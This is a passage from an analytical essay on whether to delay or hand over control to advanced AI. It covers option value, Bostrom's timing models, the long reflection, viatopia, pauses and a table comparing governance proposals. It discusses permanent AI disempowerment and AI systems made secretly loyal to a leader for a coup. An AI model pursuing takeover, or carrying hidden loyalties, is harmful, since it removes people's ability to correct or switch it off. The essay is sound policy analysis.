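| Choose the opposite of what they should | −40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Do some further harm | −50 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Cause suffering on a vast scale | −1,000 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In the top row, the successors at their worst do what we would have done, so even a slight chance that they choose well makes waiting worthwhile if the delay itself loses nothing. A score of −50 is worse than getting the handover decision wrong every time. To do that much damage, successors would have to misuse the extra time in some other way, perhaps by setting up a dictatorship. In the bottom row, waiting is worthwhile only if we are almost certain that our successors are trustworthy.

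In the table, successors are equally reliable whether losing control is harmless or catastrophic, but the critics expect them to fail when the stakes are highest. Suppose successors always hand over control if losing it is harmless, and refuse with probability s if it would be catastrophic. Waiting is then worth 20 + 40s − c, which beats handing over now only if 40s is greater than c. If s is zero, successors make the right decision 60% of the time, but waiting for them gains nothing because they hand over in every case. A good general record is therefore poor evidence that successors will use the option well, which depends on whether they would refuse a handover when they had reason to.

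Distrust of successors can be a reason to hand over control now. With the original credences, anyone whose trust falls below the thresholds in the table should do so, because handing over has a positive expected value and later people might do worse. But for someone who gives only a 0.3 chance that losing control is harmless, handing over now is worth −40, while waiting is worth 30 if successors decide correctly, before subtracting any loss from delay. Suppose successors decide correctly with probability q and otherwise hand over control regardless of what they learned. Leaving them the choice is then better than ruling out a handover forever only if q is above about 0.57. Below that, this person has a reason to bind them.

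### Binding people who may be tempted

Binding successors conflicts with the reason for waiting, which is that they may know better. Stovall (2014), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, models people who expect to be tempted but do not yet know what they ought to choose. Their uncertainty makes them want more options to choose from later, while the expected temptation makes them want fewer.

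In Stovall's example, a diner wants a healthy meal but has read conflicting studies. The diner should eat pasta if low-fat diets are healthier and steak if high-protein diets are. Whichever dish is healthier, the diner expects to be tempted by the other. A new study will appear tomorrow morning, before dinner. The best plan is to commit to neither dish tonight, read the study, and then choose a restaurant that serves only the healthier one.

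In a simple version of the model, once the diner knows which dish is healthier, a menu is worth

max[u(a) + v(a)] − max v(a)

where u(a) is how good dish a really is and v(a) is how tempting it is. Suppose the healthier dish is worth 10 and the other 0, and that the unhealthy one has a temptation of 6. A diner with both dishes on the menu will choose the healthy one, but resisting temptation takes 6 away from its value and leaves 4. If the temptation is 15, the diner gives in and gets nothing. Committing tonight to a dish picked at random is worth 5 on average, which is better than facing either temptation. Committing tomorrow morning, after the study but before dinner, is worth the full 10.

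Under the corresponding plan for a handover, people would leave the decision open until they had the main evidence about whether losing control is a catastrophe, then bind themselves before the temptation became strong. They might be tempted by a military advantage or by the profits from letting AI systems run everything. For the person with a credence of 0.3, banning handovers forever is worth 0, leaving the choice to people who will always give in is worth −40, and letting people learn and then bind themselves is worth 30, all before subtracting the loss from delay.

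This plan works only because Stovall assumes the uncertainty ends before the temptation begins. With AI, the order could easily be reversed. Companies and governments already gain from giving AI systems more to do, while the moral debate about disempowerment may go on for centuries. If the temptation comes first, people must either bind their successors based on today's evidence or trust them to resist.

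It may also be unclear which of the successors' wishes are temptations. The diner knows that wanting steak is not evidence that it is nutritious. If a later generation wanted a handover, it would be much harder to tell whether their values had drifted or they had learned something. If we call their preference a temptation only because we do not share it, binding them is not rational, and our wish to control them might itself be a temptation.

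### Replies to the criticism

Gloor concedes, in a passage quoted in the forum post, that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even a society that has reflected for a long time may have terrible outcomes left to prevent. Its members will know more, and might discover that the greatest danger is failing to stop suffering elsewhere rather than causing it. And if many people eventually adopt upside-focused views, that may be a sign that the future is going well by those views' standards. Gloor thinks these points carry significant weight for someone with a reasonably large credence in upside-focused views, but not for someone with a very small one.

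The criticism is also narrower than its slogan suggests. One commenter asked for the forum post to be retitled because its argument is about preventing extinction, and readers might take it as an attack on option value in general. The critics doubt that people trapped in a terrible future could end it, but preventing a misaligned AI or a dictator from taking control does not rely on those people, since the aim is to keep such a future from beginning. If most expected suffering lies in futures where compassionate people have lost control, the criticism even supports the broad version of the argument, which is to avoid every lock-in. However, the post's writer told another commenter that a bad lock-in could be worth having if it prevented a worse one.

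Avoiding lock-in still leaves the choice to someone, and another commenter doubts that humans would choose well even after careful reflection. They might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or punish outsiders and dissenters severely. The commenter would trust the argument most if they were the one deciding later, and compares humanity to machines bent on filling the universe with paperclips, whose long debate over whether to make them green or blue would be no comfort.

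Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less pessimistic. They argue that so many preferences are possible that future agents who differ from us will probably be indifferent to what we care about, rather than want the opposite. Partial agreement may also be enough. If we cared only about happiness, and they cared equally about happiness, beauty and knowledge, they might still produce more happiness than we could, because they would understand the universe much better. But indifference can also do great harm. The people who developed factory farming, for example, wanted cheap meat and had no wish to hurt animals.

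### Whether reflection would bring people together

How far we should trust later decision-makers depends partly on whether people's values would converge under good conditions. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi compare this idea to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough. If Bostrom's idea is right, we do not need to choose our successors very carefully, because any halfway decent society would correct its own mistakes, provided it survived and stayed free to change.

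MacAskill and Assadi object that a single immortal dictator could take society in many directions. Like anyone else, the dictator might ignore moral truths or avoid learning them. People who expected moral arguments to change their minds could irrevocably commit their resources to their present goals, or arrange never to hear the arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions that a surprising number of readers of its drafts nevertheless thought a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future.

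One reason for such optimism is that selfish wants are easier to satisfy than moral ones. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, but saving a second child does as much good as saving the first. MacAskill and Assadi write the idea as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on moral goals, f flattens out as x grows, and g keeps rising at a roughly steady rate. Suppose that, once somebody has spent x dollars on themselves, the next dollar spent that way is worth 100/x to them, while a dollar spent on moral goals is always worth 0.001. They will spend the first $100,000 on themselves and everything else on moral goals. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even a weak concern for others could end up directing nearly all their wealth.

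However, some selfish wants may never level off. People might want to live twice as long, collect twice as many galaxies or stay richer than their rivals. Their moral goals could also be mistaken, and they might fill the universe with temples to a favourite god. Present behaviour gives the argument little support. According to Forethought, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

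Full convergence may not be necessary. If even a small minority came to understand what was good and wanted to promote it, they could trade with everyone else for much of what they cared about. This depends on power being widely spread, because a minority of one in a thousand would have members among a million decision-makers but probably none among ten. Trade also creates an opening for extortion, since a group could demand resources by threatening to create whatever another group most abhors. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good, particularly on views that weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones.

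After weighing these arguments, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of 5–10% of what it could be. That is higher than the figure of under 1% in his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, but it still suggests little confidence in later decision-makers. This does not mean that the present generation should decide instead, because today's leaders can also ignore moral arguments, choose advisers who agree with them and spend most of their money on themselves. The case for waiting requires only that later people will use the option better than we would now, and how much better depends on the conditions in which they choose.

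### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for improving those conditions is the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a former Oxford research centre, in which humanity would spend a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, working out what is ultimately of value before taking an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. Other estimates of the reflection's length range from centuries to a million years. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes three stages. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then undertake the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential.

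The first stage may require the decisions that people are supposed to postpone. The forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports critics' argument that nobody could remove nearly all existential risk without making large, irreversible choices about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. Creating a world authority strong enough to guarantee safety for 10,000 years would settle much about how people should live before the discussion began.

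The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He points out that irreversible change is normal. Millions of small choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to social changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life everywhere, whereas preventing a nuclear war means stopping a few exceptional events. Ord wants to avoid that level of control and suggests only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. Rules this minimal would allow much of the gradual change that Hanson describes, including the kind that could disempower people.

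Hanson also expects the reflection to change the values of those taking part. People raised in a static world devoted to philosophical discussion might come to see that world as ideal. If ending it required near-unanimous consent, a small group could prolong it forever, turning a procedure meant to preserve options into a lock-in. If a thousand groups each had a veto and an independent 1% chance of using it, the chance that none would object would be about 1 in 23,000.

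It is also not obvious that people would reason better during such a period. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage rationality and the capacity for moral progress. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that people can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. Many moral arguments have come from people dealing with new situations, such as factory work or reliable contraception, and a society that kept everything else fixed would face fewer new situations. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that the ideas that win a very long debate might be the ones that spread best, whatever their merits.

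### Viatopia

MacAskill, who helped popularise the long reflection, now treats it as one possible form of viatopia, his term for a halfway stage on the way to an excellent future. In an essay for Forethought, he contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations usually find the design appalling. Protopians fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. For instance, they would struggle to say whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first. Someone aiming for viatopia is like a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help.

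Viatopia does not require society to stand still, so it avoids much of Hanson's objection. It also answers Gloor, who fears accidents more than mistaken conclusions, better than the long reflection does. MacAskill's provisional list of requirements for viatopia includes a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and ways of making decisions that help people achieve what they value. These would make compassionate people less likely to lose control. Ord's plan needs similar protections, but he treats them as something to secure before the reflection starts.

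The list describes what a well-placed society would have, but not how to build one or who would be in charge of it. One requirement is that the arrangements be hard to overturn. Such protection would itself be a partial lock-in, and all the doubts about present decision-makers would apply to the people designing it. It is easier to defend if it covers only the conditions for changing course, such as free debate, fair elections and limits on any one group's power. Rules of that kind forbid successors to silence their critics but leave them free to decide almost everything else.

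Hanson accepts that society might slow change in a few areas, for limited periods, to allow more time for especially important decisions. Such a pause might give people enough time to find out whether they could refuse a handover and to agree on who would have the authority to refuse it, though it would not settle moral philosophy.

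## When delay is itself irreversible

A pause can keep some options open while closing others. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes the same difficulty for a government deciding when to restrict a pollutant. If the government acts now, power stations have to buy scrubbers and can't get the money back if the pollutant turns out to be fairly harmless, which is a reason to wait. If it waits, the pollutant builds up and does damage that nobody can repair, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it can lead the government to act too early or too late.

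In Pindyck's example, ending the emissions costs $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. A plain comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now by $0.5 billion. But waiting is slightly better, because it saves an expected $1.33 billion, since the government will pay later or not at all, and adds only $1.24 billion of harm. These figures assume that 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year. If only 1% did, the damage would last longer, so waiting would add $1.49 billion of harm and the government should act at once.

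With AI, the lasting damage is a permanent handover, and the policy that prevents it is a pause. A pause also causes losses that cannot be recovered, and some of them are worse than the price of a scrubber. A government that lifts a pause after five years can still get the later benefits of AI, but it cannot save anyone who died during the pause. The advice to avoid irreversible steps therefore applies to both choices.

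### What a pause could make permanent

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI would have led to cures, some of the people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived. The number depends on how quickly the cures would have reached them. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of patients.

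Delay can also prevent a better pause later. A developer with a technological lead can use it to take extra precautions, but only while the lead lasts, and Bostrom puts present leads at a few months. If governments pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, until a dangerous system could run on an ordinary person's computer and no government could enforce a pause.

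A pause may also shift power by moving work to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. If it exempted national security, it would push AI from civilian to military control, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Governments might also need a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and a dictator could later use it. A coup or dictatorship of this kind would be a different lock-in from the one the pause was meant to prevent.

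Finally, a temporary ban might never end. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, people may think "not today", and again on every later date. This could happen even if each person's preferences stayed consistent over time. People who are neither old nor ill have good reason to wait a few decades, and by then a new generation may be in charge with the same reason to wait. Competition would probably break the cycle, unless a single power controlled AI everywhere or a global treaty was enforced too tightly for anyone to break it.

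These are among fourteen ways that Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, though he does not estimate how likely any of them is. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that many of them describe failed pauses, and that a real pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms and would end once people agreed it was safe to continue. That is a fair answer to the concerns about secret programmes and improving chips, but a weaker one to the concern about permanent bans, because a pause that successfully stops the work could still become permanent.

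### Small risks and long delays

Bostrom used to be known for the opposite emphasis. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* compares the benefits of faster technology with the harm of extinction. As Barnett (2026) summarises it in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, faster progress might save billions of lives, but a civilisation that spread through space could support far more than 10²³ lives. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than a much earlier start.

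Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay loses one ten-billionth of the value of the future because a few more galaxies drift out of reach. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 100 million years. On an impersonal view, which also counts everybody who might one day exist, the loss from delay in the handover example is close to zero.

If a great future needs advanced AI, a permanent ban loses almost as much as extinction does. A pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 7% but had a 4% chance of never ending would lower the chance of reaching that future from 90% to about 89%. Someone who accepts the argument of *Astronomical Waste* should therefore worry little about a pause that lasts a century, but a great deal about one that might never end.

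Barnett accepts the argument for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably build their own civilisation and settle space. Barnett would regard that as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not as the loss of 10²³ future lives. Barnett therefore weighs the possible deaths against the lives that AI could save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the wait.

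At Bostrom's death rate, the figure for a decade is closer to 620 million, but the conclusion is the same, since lowering the risk by one percentage point would save only 80 million of eight billion people in expectation. By this count, each year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. That assumes AI would prevent every death from the day it launched, so the required reduction is actually smaller. Barnett thinks a pause would not reduce the risk meaningfully, partly because he expects AI to become safer through use, as aeroplanes and anaesthetics did.

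The argument about replacement works only if an AI civilisation would be roughly as good as a human one. Someone who expects an AI civilisation to be empty of feeling, or full of suffering, would see replacement as an enormous loss of potential, and the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* would apply again. Barnett thinks it is confused to believe that only biological brains can have moral value. He adds that anyone who favours delay has to show that delay would permanently improve the distant future, not just postpone an inevitable transition to AI control. That demand is reasonable, because a pause after which people made the same handover, knowing no more than before, would gain nothing on the impersonal view.

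### The comparison with surgery

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view rather than an impersonal one, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without it.

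The average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Among healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% die each year. If AI-designed medicine gave everyone that death rate permanently, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Now suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody at once. Launching it gives people longer lives on average than never launching it if

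(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The threshold is high because the potential gain in lifespan is so large. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. One forum critic objected that AI might instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude. If failure meant living for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as those after success would be good, the threshold would fall to about 49%. Another critic asked who would get the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

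In this calculation, x is the chance that everybody dies, not the chance that people lose control. Bostrom points out that humans might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher still, plausibly even 100%. The model would therefore count the comfortable future under permanent AI rule as a success. This assumes that such a future is not a catastrophe, which is a question that people who favour deciding later want to leave open.

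### How long the patient should wait

A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, r the rate at which that risk falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). People get the most years of life on average if the launch takes place after

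t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the result is negative. In other words, they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, the gain from a little more research exactly equals the loss from a little more waiting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
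|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A forum commenter who recalculated the results found the error.)

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves unless the starting risk is extreme. If research reduces it by 90% a year, waiting is very useful, but the work is soon finished. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when research reduces the risk fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes many years.

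Other assumptions can change the answer. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people discount later years at 3%, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the extra centuries of life count for much less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch at once. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on particular numbers.

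Average figures also hide a conflict between people over how long to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, but someone with ten years left only about four months. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the wait.

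The formula's result depends heavily on counting only existing people. Suppose the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping it out each year until a successful launch removes them. That 0.1% replaces the 2.5% of people who die each year. With a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 29 years. An earlier timing model in Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs the one-off risk from superintelligence against accumulating dangers of this kind. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

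### Pausing late

Researchers cannot study an AGI that does not exist yet, so Bostrom assumes in a further model that safety improves fastest just after developers have built one and before they deploy it widely. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, by 25% over the following year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it widely lasts from zero to 1.3 years, depending on how far away AGI was and how much progress researchers had already made.

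In many of these cases, people do better still by reaching AGI sooner and pausing once they have it. In one, AGI would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on people stopping at the right moment, after everyone has been racing to get there.

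Bostrom also considers safety tests whose results decide when to launch. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk from about 15% to under 12%. The gain from these tests is quasi-option value, because people act differently after a pass than after a fail. But the tests can show only whether a system is likely to kill everyone, not whether people who lived safely under its control would have lost something important.

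A medical breakthrough achieved without AGI could greatly reduce the harm of waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, because people would face no more risk of death over those 50 years than they now face over ten. Ageing research could therefore strengthen the case for delay more than further argument about the value of future generations.

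### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent, though he says Bostrom has influenced him greatly. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and that it measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. He argues that if most people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström also wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

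Consent matters to option value as well as to fairness. If a few developers launch a system that nobody can switch off, they use up an option that belonged to everyone. Bostrom's models calculate what would be best for the average person, but they do not cover who is entitled to decide.

Häggström expects Bostrom to answer such criticism by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström considers this evasive because readers will take the conclusions as advice. A forum critic made the same point more harshly, arguing that anyone who assumes humanity should gamble on immortality for the present generation, and that only AI can provide it, has already decided the answer. The critic also complained that the paper states its comparison with surgery as fact.

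Bostrom replied that he had stated the assumption in the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible view, though he does not think it is correct all things considered. He also argued that governments act more as though they cared about their present citizens than as though they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on current comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts to their successors. In his older papers he took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide, and he asked whether the critic would condemn those papers too.

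The critic granted that people care less about future generations, but denied that they are indifferent. Almost any politician would be horrified to hear that everyone had become infertile, even if all those now alive would live happily. This would involve no loss in a model that includes only the length and quality of existing lives.

Another commenter calculated how the results would change if people cared a little about the future, enough to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case where the original table showed immediate launch as best, the best choice became a wait of at least four years. The case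 for hurrying therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about anyone born after them.

The same commenter pointed out that the model would treat a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody alive, though most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom answered that 97% is the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would produce extreme inequality.

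The commenter also suspected that the model could postpone the launch forever, since a formula that gives a three-year wait today might give three more years every time somebody consults it. Under the model's assumptions, however, a year of research lowers the risk, and the formula then gives a wait exactly one year shorter. If people never launch, it will be because of human failings such as the swimmer's, or because research has stalled.

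Several critics asked why the choice had to be between superintelligence and death at 80. They suggested that researchers might extend life by other means, or use less autonomous AI to do it. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that this progress has been slow. He also worried that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could come first. He wrote that the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people could become safe from both illness and disaster.

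This exchange matters for the handover example, where the loss from delay should include only the benefits that people cannot get while they keep control. If AI systems under human direction could find the cures, people would lose very little by putting off a handover. Barnett doubts that they could, because he expects specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to do far less for health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers throughout the economy. He also thinks that the same qualities make such agents both useful and dangerous. But an agent can do a worker's job without having lasting control over civilisation, so even on Barnett's view much of the benefit may not require a handover.

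### A ban that people choose

Some people might want to ban AI development permanently even if AI would probably benefit them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a typical household that can veto AI development forever. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden leap in what AI can produce, which makes the economy 50% bigger but may also change who gets the income. An AI system wrote the paper, except for a preface and an appendix.

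In the numerical example, the household starts with 70% of all consumption. A singularity has a 70% chance of going well for the household, in which case its consumption more than doubles. Otherwise the owners of AI companies take most of the gains, and the household's consumption falls by a quarter. A veto costs it 1% of its consumption every year from then on. A very risk-averse household chooses the veto, even though the good result is more than twice as likely as the bad one. It would not choose the veto if it could buy shares in the private companies that stood to gain, because then it would be better off either way.

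Chen warns in the preface that the general result holds only if extinction is left out. This is because the model gives extinction a value of zero and every level of consumption a negative value, so it ranks extinction above survival. The result about income does not depend on this scoring.

The household can only allow AI development now or ban it permanently. It cannot pause development until it finds some protection against losing its income, though that would be the natural use of option value. Such a pause might not need to be long. In a version of the model where the economy grows tenfold and the household's consumption would otherwise halve, a 30% tax on the AI owners leaves the household with 3.5 times what it had at the start, even if the government wastes more than a quarter of the revenue. A credible advance promise to share the gains could therefore remove one motive for a permanent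 ban.

### If the window closes in the handover example

In the original handover example, people who wait and learn the answer get 60 − c, where c is the delay cost, and people who hand over now get 20. This assumed that a good handover would still be available later. Let L be the probability that delay destroys it, perhaps because a ban becomes permanent, so that people keep control and get 0. Waiting is then better if

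60(1 − L) − c > 20

If c is 10, L must be below one half. If c is 25, it must be below one quarter.

The limit also depends on what happens when the window closes.

| What happens if the window closes | Value | With c at 10, waiting is better if the chance of this is below |
|---|---|---|
| A rival hands over control without learning anything | 20 | 0.75 |
| People keep control and can never have a good handover | 0 | 0.50 |
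| Somebody uses the delay to set up a permanent tyranny | −100 | 0.19 |

A careless rival is less of a problem in this example than one might expect, because the rival only does what people would have done if they hadn't waited. The problem is bigger if the rival is more reckless or selfish than they are. Tyranny is the main danger, and a moderate chance of it is enough to make waiting a mistake.

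These chances grow with time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a good handover becomes impossible, and that each year of delay loses 1. People should then wait for an answer if they expect it within about 12 years. If the yearly chance is 15%, they should wait only if they expect it within about five years. Both periods are much shorter than the time philosophers have already spent disagreeing about the value of self-government.

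People who expect to learn little should accept even less risk of losing a good future while they think. If there is only a one-in-five chance that moral argument will settle the question, waiting is worth 28 before any losses. If delay subtracts another 5, L must be below about 0.11 for waiting to be worthwhile.

### Whether delay is the default

Some of these windows could close soon. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, writes of a coming "country of geniuses in a data center". According to Häggström, Amodei thinks AI could reach that level as soon as late 2026, but that it might take a few years longer. Bostrom's scenarios range from AGI being available immediately to AGI being 20 years away.

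If Amodei is roughly right, nobody will settle what counts as a catastrophe before the technology arrives. Gaining time to learn would require a pause, and Bostrom's models suggest that the most useful pause would begin when AGI first exists. Countries and companies would need to agree on it beforehand and work out how to check that the others had stopped. Anyone who wants to keep the option of waiting may therefore have at most a few years to act. If Amodei is wrong and AGI is decades away, early preparation will have wasted some diplomatic effort, though a pause that began too early could do more harm than that.

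Barnett thinks the default should be freedom to innovate, because restraint requires governments to coerce people and he knows of no clear case where general caution about a great change proved right. He doubts, for instance, that humanity would be better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly. But Britain industrialised in steps, and Parliament could limit working hours in the mills after people saw how the work harmed children. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a good precedent for letting companies try AI systems they can withdraw, but a poor one for a handover that nobody could correct.

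A short delay is still easier to reverse than a permanent handover of control, because people who pause for a year can usually launch afterwards. This supports a presumption in favour of waiting, as long as the pause will end and people will use it to learn something. The presumption weakens as the pause gets longer, because deaths accumulate, opportunities are lost and the easiest safety research is soon done. It does not support a permanent ban, which, like a handover, would leave later decision-makers little choice, though only about advanced AI.

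## How AI interventions rank by the options they preserve

Most proposals for governing AI fall somewhere between a permanent ban and a permanent handover, and many keep some choices open while closing others. One way to compare them is to ask what each would do under each definition of catastrophe, which later choices it would keep open or close off, and how easily people could undo it if it turned out badly.

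The table applies these questions to eight proposals. Every entry is a judgement, and someone who expected different effects would fill it in differently.

| Proposal | If extinction is the catastrophe | If permanent disempowerment is | If curtailed potential is | Options kept | Options closed | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk if AIs accept correction | Helps if AIs also have good values | Using advanced AI, correcting it, switching it off | Few directly, but safer AIs make a handover more tempting | Easy to stop, though the findings remain |
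| Slowdown with an expiry date | Lowers the risk if safety work continues | Gives time to build checks on power | Gives time to reflect, with a small loss from delay | Launching later, or renewing the slowdown | Cures for people who die meanwhile, perhaps a technological lead | Easy, since it lapses by default |
| Indefinite ban | Lowers the risk from AI but not from other dangers | Prevents a handover, but enforcement may concentrate power | Huge loss if a great future needs AI | Life under human control without advanced AI | Every future that needs advanced AI | Uncertain, and harder as enforcers gain power |
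| Safeguards against AI-enabled coups | Little direct effect | Help people keep a say | Lower the risk of a lasting tyranny | Changing governments and policies | Fast action by one leader alone | Easy |
| Postponing claims on space | Little direct effect | Stops one group from outgrowing the rest | Large benefit if early claims would last | Every way of sharing out space | Early use of its resources | Easy, unlike undoing a claim |
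| Reauthorisation clauses | Little direct effect | Help if people can still refuse renewal | Help people correct mistakes | Amending or ending each law | Guarantees that later majorities cannot touch | Easy while legislatures have real power |
| Permanent legal rights for AIs | Unclear: AIs have less reason to rebel but more power | Raise the risk if they include votes | Large gain or loss, depending on whether AIs can feel | The AIs' own choices | Withdrawing or redesigning the rights | Very hard |
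| Strong, permanent world government | Lowers the risk | Raises the risk of rulers nobody can remove | Probable loss | Survival and worldwide coordination | Rival political systems, and leaving | Very hard |

### Four ways to keep options open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes four measures for keeping options open: preventing autocracy once AGI exists, delaying decisions about who may claim resources in space, making major commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development. He expects many of the essay's ideas to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

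The first measure responds to new ways of seizing control of a state. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader, make that loyalty undetectable, or give a small group sole use of systems that excel at strategy and cyberattacks. MacAskill suggests making AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it. These safeguards would mainly remove one leader's ability to act quickly and alone, which a government might occasionally need in a real emergency.

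Stopping autocratic countries from dominating the world is harder to do without side effects. MacAskill's suggestions include speeding up AI development in democracies, restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of models. He concedes that many of these actions carry risks, such as contributing to an international arms race. A race would leave less time to learn, so the first measure could undermine the fourth.

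MacAskill partly reconciles them by arguing that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the crucial moment without losing its lead. But such a country might use its lead to rule everyone else, and he thinks even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed human labour. He therefore prefers plans that divide the leader's power among companies in one country, among a coalition of democracies or across a fully global project.

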